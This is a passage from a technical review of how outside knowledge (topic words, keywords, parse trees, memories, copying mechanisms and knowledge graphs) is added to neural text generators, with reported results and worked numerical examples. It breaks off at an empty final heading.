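| Paraphrasing, Quora | topic words | BLEU | 28.76 | 31.75 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | TextRank keywords | ROUGE-2 | 15.66 | 17.12 |
| Summaries, Gigaword | TextRank keywords | ROUGE-2 | 23.61 | 23.93 |
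| Summaries, Gigaword | keywords from a trained extractor | ROUGE-2 | 23.61 | 25.06 |
| Question generation, SQuAD | keywords from a trained extractor | BLEU | 14.72 | 15.87 |

These gains are mostly small, and they come from systems without large-scale pretraining. The dialogue figures are from the validation data that Xing and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. On the test data, perplexity fell from 133.1 to 122.8, and part of that gain may come from the outside posts used to train the topic model. The two Gigaword results suggest that a trained extractor is better than TextRank, but the system with the trained extractor could also copy keywords into the summary, which may explain part of the difference.

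### When a feature is wrong

If a feature is wrong, it can narrow the choice of output to unsuitable words. Suppose someone writes "This wine is so dry" and the topic model assigns it the topic of skin care. The decoder then receives up to 100 irrelevant words, and "hydrate" and "moisturize" get extra probability. Topic probabilities give weaker guidance than a list of words, so they may do less harm when they are wrong.

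Keywords fail in a similar way. If no word in a text represents its content, an extractor still has to pick one, and the summary may focus on a side issue. Choosing keywords from a fixed list avoids arbitrary picks, but the list may not contain the right word.

Xing and colleagues observed this in an experiment. When they replaced topic attention with the joined vectors, the share of unusable replies rose by more than four percentage points to 34.8%, higher than with no topic words at all. They attribute the rise to irrelevant topic words that topic attention would have given less weight.

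### Whether pretrained models still need grammar

Pretraining gives a model far more text from which to learn grammar. Researchers test what it has learned with probes, small models trained to predict a grammatical property from a larger model's internal vectors. Much of this work studied BERT, a pretrained transformer that learned by filling in missing words. *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* (Glavaš and Vulić, 2021) reviews the results. Probes can predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors, and after a simple transformation, the distances between the vectors reflect the distances between words in a parse tree, even though BERT was pretrained without parse trees.

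A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Glavaš and Vulić also cite studies in which BERT often made similar predictions for normal sentences and for sentences with their words shuffled. A better test is to supply the grammar and see whether the model improves.

*Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (Sachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this by adding a network to BERT in which each word attends only to its neighbours in the parse tree. One of the tasks was semantic role labelling, or identifying who did what to whom. The table shows the results on news text for the version that mixes the tree information into BERT's own attention. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

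| Source of the parse trees | Words linked to the right parent | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trees | – | 87.5 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on similar news text | 92.7% | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | taken as correct | 91.0 |

Parse trees made by people helped a lot, but those made by a parser did not help. Sachan and colleagues conclude that automatic parses largely repeat information BERT has already learned. The human trees presumably helped because they had the correct links where the parser made mistakes. Many such links depend on meaning, as in "I saw the man with the telescope", where either person could have the telescope. An annotator who resolves the ambiguity adds an interpretation that a program may not be able to compute from the words.

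On other tasks the trees helped even less. Even human-made trees did not improve named entity recognition. For identifying relations between entities, automatic parses lowered F1 from 77.1 to 72.5 when mixed into BERT's attention, and raised it only to 77.4 when applied after BERT. Parsing errors also hurt models trained on human-made trees more than models trained on automatic ones, apparently because the latter had learned to rely less on the trees.

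Glavaš and Vulić instead tried to put the grammar into the weights by training BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to parse sentences before training them on language-understanding tasks. BERT's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 92.4% to 91.9% at recognizing paraphrases. On a set of trick questions where grammar matters more, BERT gained 3.4 points, while RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on more text, lost 2.9 points.

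Glavaš and Vulić found larger gains with a multilingual version of BERT, but grammar was probably not the main reason. Training the model to parse Chinese sentences raised its accuracy on Chinese paraphrases from 76.4% to 78.7%. Training it instead to fill in missing words in the same sentences, without grammatical labels, raised its accuracy to 78.6%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from training on more Chinese text.

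Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and both tested classification or labelling rather than writing. They are good evidence that pretraining makes automatic parses less useful in English, but only indirect evidence about text generation. Neither covers keywords or topics. A current model can probably find an article's keywords without help, but a keyword from the user can show which of several good outputs the user wants.

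### Languages with little text

Models learn much less grammar from pretraining for languages that hardly appear in the training data. *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (Purushothama, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding dictionary entries and written-out parses to the prompt improves translation for Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language. Quality was measured with BERTScore, which compares the output with a human translation using a pretrained model's vectors instead of exact words. Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, scored 0.839 with the sentence alone, 0.855 with a parse, 0.857 with dictionary entries and 0.875 with everything.

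In one example, Gemma produced "Give to the poor" with the dictionary, and adding the grammar changed this to "He gave to the poor", which is close to the correct "he gave them to the poor". Automatic parses worked about as well as human-made ones. However, the fullest prompt also included explanations of difficult Coptic constructions that the researchers wrote, so not all of its advantage came from the parser.

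*Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes, 2026) dropped those explanations and extended the test to five languages, using simple taggers and parsers trained on small collections of annotated sentences. The table gives BLEU scores with automatic parses for four of the languages, on the sentences used during development. Chintang is spoken in Nepal, Beja in Sudan, and Chukchi in the far east of Russia.

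| Language and model | Sentence only | With dictionary | With dictionary and parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chintang, GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Beja, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Chukchi, GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Coptic, Gemma 4 | 6.6 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| Coptic, GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.8 |

The parse nearly doubled the Chintang score but added little for Coptic with GPT-5.6 Terra, which had already learned some Coptic. Thronson and colleagues found that adding the parser's table to the dictionary significantly improved BERTScore for every combination of language and model except Coptic with GPT-5.6 Terra. This fits the forecast Sennrich and Haddow made ten years earlier.

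One Chintang sentence means "It's said they didn't speak for a while". Given only a dictionary, GPT-5.6 Terra translated it as "Please speak for a moment". Given a human-made parse as well, it wrote "They reportedly did not speak for a while". The dictionary supplied the words, and the parse's grammatical labels helped the model recover the negation, the subject and the fact that the statement was hearsay.

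The Chintang parser helped even though it linked only 83% of words to the right parent, while a 93% accurate English parser did not help BERT. The tasks differ, but what the models had already learned probably matters more. The Chintang parser was trained on up to about 10,000 hand-annotated words, and GPT-5.6 Terra may have been trained on very little Chintang text. So although the parse is computed from the input, it also adds outside knowledge about Chintang, much as the topic words added knowledge from other posts.

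The translations are still poor. A BLEU score of 8 means that little of the wording matches the human translation, and in Beja the model wrote "They wanted to kill him" instead of "They wanted to eat him". A parse is also of limited use when the words are unknown. The Chukchi dictionary had entries for fewer than 10% of the words in the text, and the gains in Chukchi were small. Neither study had people rate the translations.

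The form of the grammatical information matters too. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the example translations in grammar books helped but the explanations did not. The paper therefore compares a plain list of the relevant rules with a step-by-step analysis based on the same rules and a human-made parse. The analysis starts with the smallest phrases and leaves blanks for their meanings. For "The monkey eats a banana", the model would work out "the monkey" and "a banana" before combining them with "eats".

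This worked better than the list for most models, with gains of up to 5.6 BLEU points on Chintang and smaller ones on Xibe, a language of northwest China. The smallest model had mixed results. Training models to produce the analyses themselves helped less, because they learned the format but often got the content wrong.

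## Memory: stored facts that the decoder can read and copy

Keywords and parse trees come from the input, so they don't include outside facts such as a driver's distance to the nearest café. To give that distance, the model needs a list of cafés. One way to provide the list is a memory, a table of vectors that the network reads while it generates its output. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers built small memories for question answering and chatbots. Current memories range from billions of trained parameters inside a language model to notes that an AI agent writes about its user.

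### Reading a memory

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that reads a short story and answers a question about it, usually with one word. It turns each sentence of the story into two vectors. The first, mᵢ, serves to find the sentence, and the second, cᵢ, holds what the sentence contributes once found. The question becomes a vector u. One read of the memory then takes three steps:

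pᵢ = exp(u · mᵢ) / [exp(u · m₁) + … + exp(u · mₙ)]

o = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

u′ = u + o

Here u · mᵢ, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, scores how well the question matches sentence i. The first two lines are ordinary attention, with stored facts in place of input words. The third line adds the result to the question, and the network reads the memory again with u′ instead of u. After the last read, a softmax over the vocabulary gives the answer.

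In an example with invented numbers, the question is "Where is the milk?" and u is (1, 0).

| Fact | mᵢ | cᵢ | First score | First weight | Second score | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John took the milk | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) | 2 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| John moved to the hallway | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.11 | 4.72 | 0.97 |
| Mary went to the office | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 |

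The first read returns o = (−0.68, 2.36), so u′ is (0.32, 2.36). This read mostly retrieves the sentence about who has the milk, and the second retrieves the sentence about where that person went. A single read couldn't do this reliably, because the sentence about the hallway doesn't mention milk.

The trained network behaved in much the same way. For a similar story, it gave "John took the milk there" a weight of 0.88 in the first read and 1.00 in the second, then moved all its weight to "John moved to the hallway" in the third. It learned which sentences mattered from questions and answers alone.

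The test had 20 kinds of simple puzzle with a total vocabulary of 177 words. With 1,000 training questions per puzzle, the average error was 25.8% when the network read the memory once, 15.6% with two reads and 13.3% with three. For questions that depend on two facts, a second read cut the error from 62.0% to 15.6%. A recurrent network without a separate memory had an average error of 51.3%. But the error on finding a route between places stayed at about 90% regardless of the number of reads. Some training runs also failed badly because of their random starting weights, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

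### Keys, values and noisy entries

A question usually matches one part of a fact, and its answer is another part. "Who directed Blade Runner?" matches the first two parts of the triple (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott), and the answer is the third. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch et al., 2016) therefore splits each memory entry into a key, which the network compares with the question, and a value, which it reads out. It also stores every triple in reverse to handle questions like "What did Ridley Scott direct?" For ordinary text, the key can be a seven-word window around a name, and the value either the name itself or the title of the article.

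They tested this on WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 questions about films, with three memories: a film database, the films' Wikipedia articles, and triples that a program had extracted from those articles. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the network's first choice was right.

| Contents of the memory | Plain memory network | Key-value memory |
|---|---|---|
| Film database | 78.5 | 93.9 |
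| Wikipedia articles | 69.9 | 76.2 |
| Automatically extracted triples | 63.4 | 68.3 |

A system with no memory, which only learned to match questions with answers, scored 54.4%. Adding the extracted triples raised this score less than adding the articles they came from, because the extraction program made so many mistakes. Only 56% of its subject-object pairs matched the database.

But the articles were also much harder to use than the database. To find out why, Miller and colleagues generated artificial articles from the database, so that no fact was missing. Even when every relation had a single fixed sentence pattern, accuracy fell from 93.9% with the database to 82.9%. It fell to 76.0% when some sentences called the film "it", and to 74.0% when some sentences combined several facts. The experiment thus separates the effect of missing information from that of information that is hard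 to extract, within one system. The 93.9% overstates how well databases work in general, though, because Miller and colleagues had generated the questions from this database's own triples.

A softmax read computes a score for every entry, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues warned that this might not scale to larger memories. Their puzzles needed at most the 50 most recent sentences. Miller and colleagues used an ordinary word index to find entries whose keys shared an uncommon word with the question, and scored only those. This saves a lot of computation, but it leaves out relevant entries that are worded differently.

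### Copying words

Reading a fact is not enough if the decoder can't write it. A decoder with a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words has no way to produce a surname outside that list. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, dealt with this in news summaries by letting the decoder copy from the article. Their pointer-generator gives each word w the probability

P(w) = g × P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) × (total attention on every occurrence of w in the article)

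where g is the probability of generating a word instead of copying one. The network computes g afresh at each step.

For example, suppose g is 0.2 and the name "Buhari" is not in the vocabulary but occurs twice in the article, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Its probability is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.56. If "president" has a vocabulary probability of 0.3 and an attention weight of 0.1, its probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

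Copying raised ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words with the human summary, from 31.33 to 36.44, and required 1,153 extra weights in a network of 21.5 million. Tripling the vocabulary of the model without copying did not help. For an article about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria, the model without copying wrote the unknown-word marker in place of his name. It also wrote that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy", where the article used the rarer word "thwart" and referred to criminals.

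A model can copy words correctly but lose the connections between them. In the article, Buhari planned to fight corruption throughout Nigeria and to curb violence in the northeast. The pointer-generator wrote that he planned to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". This merges two separate plans into one that he never announced, although See and colleagues described the summary as repetitive but accurate. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) found such errors in these systems more generally and traced them to attention jumping wrongly from one part of the article to another.

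A model that can copy also writes less in its own words. In See and colleagues' system, the average value of g, the weight given to generating a word rather than copying one, was about 0.53 by the end of training, but it dropped to 0.17 when the model had to write without seeing the correct earlier words. The final version, which also had a penalty for repetition, copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. Its ROUGE-1 score was 39.53, slightly below the 40.34 from using the article's first three sentences as the summary.

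### Copying from a database

The pointer-generator can copy only what is in its input. He, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Generating Natural Answers by Incorporating Copying and Retrieving Mechanisms in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, added a third source, a set of triples about the person or thing in the question:

P(w) = g₁ × P_vocab(w) + g₂ × P_question(w) + g₃ × P_facts(w)

The weights g₁, g₂ and g₃ add up to one. When asked where the actor Jet Li is from, the system is meant to answer "Jet Li was born in Beijing. He is now a Singaporean citizen." It can copy "Jet Li" from the question and "Beijing" from a triple. It has to generate "was born in". It also has to generate "He" and "Singaporean", because the triples contain only "Male" and "Singapore". Yu and colleagues list later systems with similar modes for keywords, knowledge graphs and background documents. The extra score for topic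 words in the dry-skin chatbot works similarly.

He and colleagues first tested the system on artificial questions about birthdays and gender, with a made-up database of 80,000 people. It got every detail right in 87.4% of its answers, compared with 3.7% for a model that could copy only from the question. They then added 2,000 people who were not in the training data. The system gave their birth dates about as accurately as before, since it could copy them. But the score for getting the name or the pronoun right fell from 100% to 75.1%, and the share of fully correct answers fell to 63.8%.

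The system correctly answered 56.6% of real questions from Chinese websites. An earlier model that could take a single fact from the database but not copy from the question scored 45.1%, and the model that could copy only from the question scored 8.7%. These figures need some caution because the system received the correct subject of each question in advance, and in a sample of 200 training and test examples, only 44% had a question and answer that matched the attached facts. The system could also pick the wrong fact, as when it named Feng Xiaogang as the maker of the film *The Iron Triangle* instead of Tsui Hark, Johnnie To and Ringo Lam.

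### Two early chatbots with memories

Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, used memories for open-ended conversation. They collected 23 million general conversations from Twitter, about a million more that mentioned a particular restaurant, shop or other place, and 1.1 million tips that customers had left on the website Foursquare. For each message about a place, a search program picked the ten tips whose words best matched it. The network read these tips once, as in the first three equations of this section, and the decoder started from u′. Because the tips are looked up for each message, new ones can go into the memory without retraining.

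The chatbot with tips had nearly twice the BLEU score of the one trained on general conversations. But an intermediate version, which trained on the conversations about places without seeing any tips, shows that the memory was only part of the reason:

| What the chatbot had | BLEU | Perplexity on conversations about places |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 0.55 | 214.4 |
| Conversations about places as well | 0.80 | 82.5 |
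| Conversations about places, with tips | 1.08 | 77.6 |

The tips account for about half of the rise in BLEU and hardly any of the fall in perplexity. BLEU was also close to zero throughout (out of 100), so human ratings are more useful. Judges found the chatbot with tips slightly more informative than the general one (0.521 to 0.479, where 0.5 is a tie) and about equally appropriate. The intermediate version was no more informative than the general one, so this small gain probably came from the tips.

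A variant with extra training to reproduce the tips gave some poor replies. When someone wished that a restaurant had another vegetarian option besides its "shroomburger", it replied "This is the best j.crew in the world. Try the lemonade!" In another reply it called a restaurant one of its favourite places and then described the service as lackluster, apparently combining tips from customers who disagreed. Unlike Wizard of Wikipedia, a later collection of conversations, the data did not record which tip, if any, a human reply was based on. *A Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Neural Conversation Model* (2019) beat this chatbot on the same data, in automatic scores and human ratings, by ranking retrieved replies together with generated ones.

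*Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) combines repeated memory reads with copying, for assistants that help people find a restaurant or a route. Its memory holds the words of the conversation and triples such as (The Westin, distance, 5 miles). At each step the decoder points at a memory entry, or at a special marker if it should generate a word from the vocabulary instead. If it points at the Westin triple, it writes "5 miles".

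Mem2Seq was trained on 2,425 conversations between drivers and an in-car assistant and tested on 304. To "Where can I get tea?", a plain sequence-to-sequence model replied "I have a away from away would you like the address". Mem2Seq correctly named the Palo Alto Cafe, 4 miles away. The table shows F1 for names, distances and similar details in the replies.

| System | All conversations | Navigation only |
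|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence-to-sequence | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| With attention | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| With attention and copying | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Mem2Seq, one read | 32.4 | 24.6 |
| Mem2Seq, three reads | 33.4 | 20.0 |
| Mem2Seq, six reads | 23.6 | 4.4 |

Most of the gain came with a single read, and six reads were worse than one. Repeated reading helped a lot in the milk puzzle, where one fact leads to the next, but a driver's question often needs only one row of a table. Even the best version got most details wrong, although it received only the section of the database relevant to each conversation. A real assistant would first have to find that section.

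### Similar contexts as memory

A memory can also hold pieces of text instead of facts. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a finished language model and ran it over its own training text, about 103 million tokens. For each position, they stored the model's vector for the preceding context as the key and the token that came next as the value. When the model writes, it looks up the stored contexts closest to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into its own prediction:

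P(w) = λ × P_neighbours(w) + (1 − λ) × P_model(w)

A neighbour at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d). Suppose the text so far is "The painter was born in" and the three nearest contexts continue with "Lyon", "Paris" and "Lyon", at distances 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the neighbours give "Lyon" a probability of about 0.76. If the model alone gives it 0.05 and λ is 0.25, its probability in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.23.

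This method, called kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours"), lowered perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79 without further training, and helped most with rare patterns such as facts. The model had already trained on every stored context, so the obvious explanation is that it had not retained some of the text and the memory supplied it.

Looking up forgotten text explains only part of the gain. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without a memory, by combining predictions from two different internal vectors of the same model. It also found that an approximate search, which sometimes misses the nearest contexts, worked better than an exact one. A less accurate search should not help if the benefit comes purely from retrieving forgotten text. So a drop in perplexity after adding a memory is weak evidence that the model lacked the stored facts.

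The method also needs a lot of storage and computation, because it keeps an entry for every token of text and searches all the entries for each token it generates. Its advantage is that replacing the memory with contexts from another field adapts the model to that field without retraining.

### Memories trained with the model

A network can also have a large built-in table that is filled during training, rather than with contexts saved afterward. *Memory Layers at Scale*, a 2024 paper from Meta, did this with tables of keys and values containing up to 128 billion weights. For each token, a memory layer finds the few keys that best match the network's current state and adds a weighted average of their values to that state. The table can therefore grow very large while the computation per token hardly changes.

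The models with memory layers did better than ordinary models trained with more than twice the computation, especially on factual questions. But the memory models had many more weights, which need storage even if using them takes little computation. A fairer comparison is with a mixture of experts, a network that also has many weights but sends each token through only a few of its parts. The memory models also did better than these when both computation and the number of weights were equal.

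Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, looks up trained vectors by address instead of searching for matching keys. It computes the address from the last two or three tokens with a fixed formula. For example, after "Alexander the Great" it can fetch a vector for the whole phrase, so the network doesn't have to infer from three separate words that they name one person. Because different phrases can share an address and the same phrase can have different meanings, the network also computes how much of the fetched vector to use in the current context.

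DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-weight model containing Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. As with kNN-LM, recall of facts can't fully explain the improvement. According to DeepSeek, the lookup means the network's early layers don't have to piece together common phrases, which leaves more of the network for harder work.

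In both designs, the memory is part of the weights, θ, and stays fixed after training. Its entries are vectors that people can't read, so nobody can update a fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by editing an entry.

### Memories that agents write

An assistant that works with the same person for months needs a memory it can update. Many current agents keep one in plain text. They save conversations and records of finished tasks, then search them for text relevant to a new request, much as a search program finds passages in documents. The simplest systems store every note separately and look for notes whose vectors are similar to the request's. Others arrange the notes by topic in a tree, or build a graph that links the people and things mentioned in them.

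*H-MEM* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It extracts events from each conversation and places them at the bottom of a tree. When events are close in both time and meaning, it summarizes them one level up, and later summarizes the summaries, over periods such as a day, a week and a month. A separate graph connects people, places and organizations across conversations. A language model splits each question into smaller ones and decides whether each needs recent details, long-term summaries or both. The system then finds the relevant names in the graph and follows them to the events and summaries in the tree. On three tests of long-term memory, H-MEM was more accurate than the other leading memory systems it was compared with.

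Notes go out of date, and a good match for the question may no longer be true. H-MEM ranks what it finds partly by similarity to the question, partly by how well the dates fit, and partly by a score modelled on human forgetting:

R = exp(−t / [τ × (1 + η × ln(1 + n))])

Here t is the time since the system last merged new information into the note, n is the number of merges, and τ and η control the speed of forgetting. Repetition slows the decline, which is sensible for lasting preferences but risky for facts that change. For example, with τ = 30 days and η = 1, a user's old address that the system has merged 20 times, most recently 40 days ago, scores 0.72. A new address that it merged once, 20 days ago, scores only 0.67. The date score may correct this, but only if the question indicates what time it refers to.

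Another option is to control what enters the memory. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, give the example of a medical practice that wants an assistant to use old phone calls to learn when a nurse should involve a doctor, without also learning the outdated medical advice in them. Their model reads each document together with a written instruction about what to learn from it, and stores the result as vectors. Its weights stay the same, and it answers later questions from the vectors instead of the document.

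One test used deliberately false statements, such as "Angola is in Antarctica", so that the model could only have learned them from the document. The model had to adopt the statements it was instructed to learn, ignore the others, and still answer that Kenya is in Africa. It did this better than models that had the documents in their prompt or searched for them, even when those models had extra training for the task. Those models often failed to ignore irrelevant material in their input. However, the main tests supplied an explicit instruction with every document. For the phone calls, somebody would have to know which advice was outdated before writing such an instruction.

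## Knowledge graphs: linked facts as added knowledge

A knowledge graph stores triples as a network, with things as nodes and relations as the links between them. A program can start from a word in the input and follow the links to things the input does not mention. For example, the triple (volcano, made of, lava) links "volcano" to "lava", a word that may be useful in a story about an eruption.

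Many of these systems use ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge. It has facts such as (Paris, capital of, France) and looser associations, such as between "free" and "cost". From 2018, researchers connected such graphs to text generators and usually reported gains of one or two BLEU points. Later tests with scrambled graphs and random facts suggest that the facts themselves may not cause such gains.

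### From the input to a word from the graph

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Language Generation with Multi-Hop Reasoning on Commonsense Knowledge Graph*, added ConceptNet to the small version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Their system, GRF, first matches the nouns and verbs of the input to nodes. It then collects the neighbours of those nodes, and the neighbours' neighbours. If C is the set of matched nodes and N(C) the set of their neighbours, *Diversifying Content Generation for Commonsense Reasoning with Mixture of Knowledge Graph Experts* (2022) defines this two-step neighbourhood as

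V = C ∪ N(C) ∪ N(N(C))

Common words have so many links that V can become huge. So at each step, GRF keeps only the 100 new nodes with the most links from nodes it already has. This leaves about 200 nodes and 1,100 to 1,300 triples per input.

Before writing each token, GRF gives every node a score. Matched nodes start at 1, and the score then spreads along the links:

s(v) = highest value of [γ × s(u) + R(u, r, v)], for any link r from a scored node u to v

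R is a number between 0 and 1 for how relevant the triple is to what the decoder is about to write, and γ, which Ji and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much of the previous node's score carries over. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With invented values of R, an input that mentions a volcano might give:

| Node | Reached from | R | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| volcano | the input | – | 1 | 0.22 |
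| lava | volcano | 0.9 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.33 |
| mountain | volcano | 0.2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.16 |
| heat | lava | 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.29 |

Finally, GRF combines the probabilities from its vocabulary and the graph, much as the pointer-generator combines those from generating and copying. If the graph has a weight of 0.6 and gives "lava" a probability of 0.33, while GPT-2 alone gives it 0.01, the final probability is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.20. In one real case, GRF started from "adopt" and "puppy", moved through nearby verbs and selected "play", with a weight of 0.64 on the graph.

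### Entities as vectors

To compute R, the network needs a vector for every node and relation. The most widely used method for making such vectors, TransE, treats a relation as a shift from one entity to another. For a true triple, it aims for

u + r ≈ v

If the vectors for Tokyo, "capital of" and Japan are (1, 2), (2, −1) and (3, 1), then Tokyo plus "capital of" equals Japan exactly. Often, though, an exact fit for every fact is impossible without losing distinctions between entities. Tokyo and Osaka are both located in Japan, so an exact solution would put both cities at the same point, Japan minus "located in". Training therefore produces an approximate fit, and the vectors lose some detail.

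The simplest way to use these vectors is to join them to the word vectors, as Sennrich and Haddow did with grammatical tags. Wang and colleagues describe a translation system that does this, and a summarizer that uses a separate attention mechanism for the entity vectors. Yu and colleagues point out that the word and entity vectors are trained separately, so the model has to learn how the two relate. The model also can't follow links in the graph, because it receives only the finished vectors.

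*Commonsense Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Graph Attention* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2018) used TransE vectors but kept the links between entities available. Its chatbot, CCM, retrieves a small graph of neighbours for each word of a message. The encoder adds a weighted average of that graph's triples to the word's vector. At every step of the reply, the decoder weighs the graphs, then the triples within each graph, and can output an entity from one of those triples.

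When someone asked "Why are you so breakable?", CCM replied "Because I'm a brittle man", using the triple (brittle, related to, breakable). No system in the test had "breakable" in its vocabulary, and the plain model's reply had unknown-word markers in place of its two nouns.

| System | Perplexity | Graph entities per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence-to-sequence | 47.02 | 0.72 |
| Memory of triples | 46.85 | 0.76 |
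| Copying from separate triples | 40.27 | 0.96 |
| CCM | 39.18 | 1.18 |

Copying alone accounts for most of the fall in perplexity. Human judges saw a clearer benefit from the graph attention, rating CCM's reply more informative than the copying system's in 64.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. However, the data favoured systems with a graph, because Zhou and colleagues kept only Reddit exchanges in which a ConceptNet triple linked a word in the message to a word in the reply. Ordinary conversation does not always contain such links.

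### Triples as sentences, and paths through the graph

Another option is to use templates to turn triples into sentences, such as "A volcano is made of lava", and continue training a language model on those sentences. This avoids the mismatch between word and entity vectors, but the model is trained on each fact in isolation and has no access to the graph when generating text.

Ji and colleagues tested a similar method by training GPT-2 on the commonsense sentences from which ConceptNet was built. In a task where the model explains what happened between two events, the extra training lowered BLEU slightly, from 9.80 to 9.62. On story endings, it raised BLEU from 10.2 to 10.4 and made the wording more varied.

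Path-finding systems instead select a chain of links. Some collect many candidate paths by random walks and rank them. Others use reinforcement learning to train a program to choose one link at a time, rewarding it for ending at a useful entity and sometimes for keeping the path short. Since a path is a sequence, an ordinary encoder can process it and a person can inspect it. The search is difficult because the number of possible paths grows quickly with length. If every node has 50 links, there are 2,500 two-step paths and 125,000 three-step paths from any starting node. A few selected paths may also miss much of the relevant context.

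### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network doesn't have to choose a path. It updates every node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. In GRF, one update of node v is

m = average of W₁(u − r), over every neighbour u and the relation r that links it to v

v′ = ReLU(m + W₂v)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The subtraction comes from TransE, where Tokyo plus "capital of" roughly equals Japan, so Japan minus "capital of" is an estimate of Tokyo.

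Suppose that W₁ and W₂ leave vectors unchanged and that Tokyo has two neighbours, Japan and Asia. Japan contributes (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2). Asia's vector is (4, 0) and the vector for its link, "located in", is (1, −4), so Asia contributes (4, 0) − (1, −4) = (3, 4). The average of the two contributions is (2, 3), and adding Tokyo's own vector, (1, 2), gives (3, 5). After one update, Tokyo's vector contains information from its neighbours, and after a second it also contains information from their neighbours.

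GRF combines two such updates with the path scores described above. The table compares its BLEU scores with those of the same GPT-2 trained on each task without a graph.

| Task | GPT-2 | GRF |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened between two events | 9.80 | 11.62 |
| Explain why a statement makes no sense | 15.63 | 17.19 |
| Write the ending of a story | 10.2 | 11.0 |

In one test, the models had to explain why a family went on a cruise but afterwards spent every summer at the beach instead. GPT-2 answered that they had a great time on the beach, and GRF that they got seasick on the cruise. Across the three tasks, human judges found GRF's text more reasonable in 45% to 56% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 19% to 21%. Removing the path scores lowered BLEU on the first task to 10.67, so the scores account for about half of the gain.

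*KG-BART* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2020) works on a more artificial task, CommonGen. The model receives a few words, such as "river", "fish", "net" and "catch", and must use them all in a sentence about an everyday scene. GPT-2 wrote "A fish is catching in a net", in which the fish does the catching instead of being caught.

KG-BART adds the knowledge graph ConceptNet to BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder. Its encoder uses the relations among the input words, and its decoder also uses neighbouring words in the graph that might describe them. KG-BART chooses these neighbours by their total similarity to all the input words. For "ski", "skier" and "mountain", it ranks "snowy" above "flat".

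KG-BART scored 30.9 on BLEU to BART's 26.3, and human judges rated its sentences 4.27 out of 5 to BART's 4.02. But KG-BART also had an extra phase of pretraining, in which it filled in missing concepts. Without that phase its BLEU score was 27.9, so the graph by itself may account for only about a third of the gain over BART.

### Graphs taken from the text itself

A program can also build a graph from the input. If a long article mentions the same person in six paragraphs, the graph brings the statements about that person together at one node. Like a parse tree, the graph makes the input's information easier to use without adding outside facts. Yu and colleagues describe a summarizer that uses such a graph and whose summaries contained correct answers to 10% more questions about the topic.

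*Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs with Graph Transformers* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Bekal and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that writes the abstract of a scientific paper from its title and a graph. An extraction program made the graph from the real abstract, so the input already contained many of the technical terms in the text the system was supposed to write. This is a reasonable test of turning graphs into prose, but it can't show that an existing knowledge graph supplies what a title lacks.

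Different encodings led to quite different scores on the same data. The original system scored 14.30 BLEU, while two later systems listed in *Modeling Graph Structure via Relative Position for Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2020) scored about 18.

### How large the gains are

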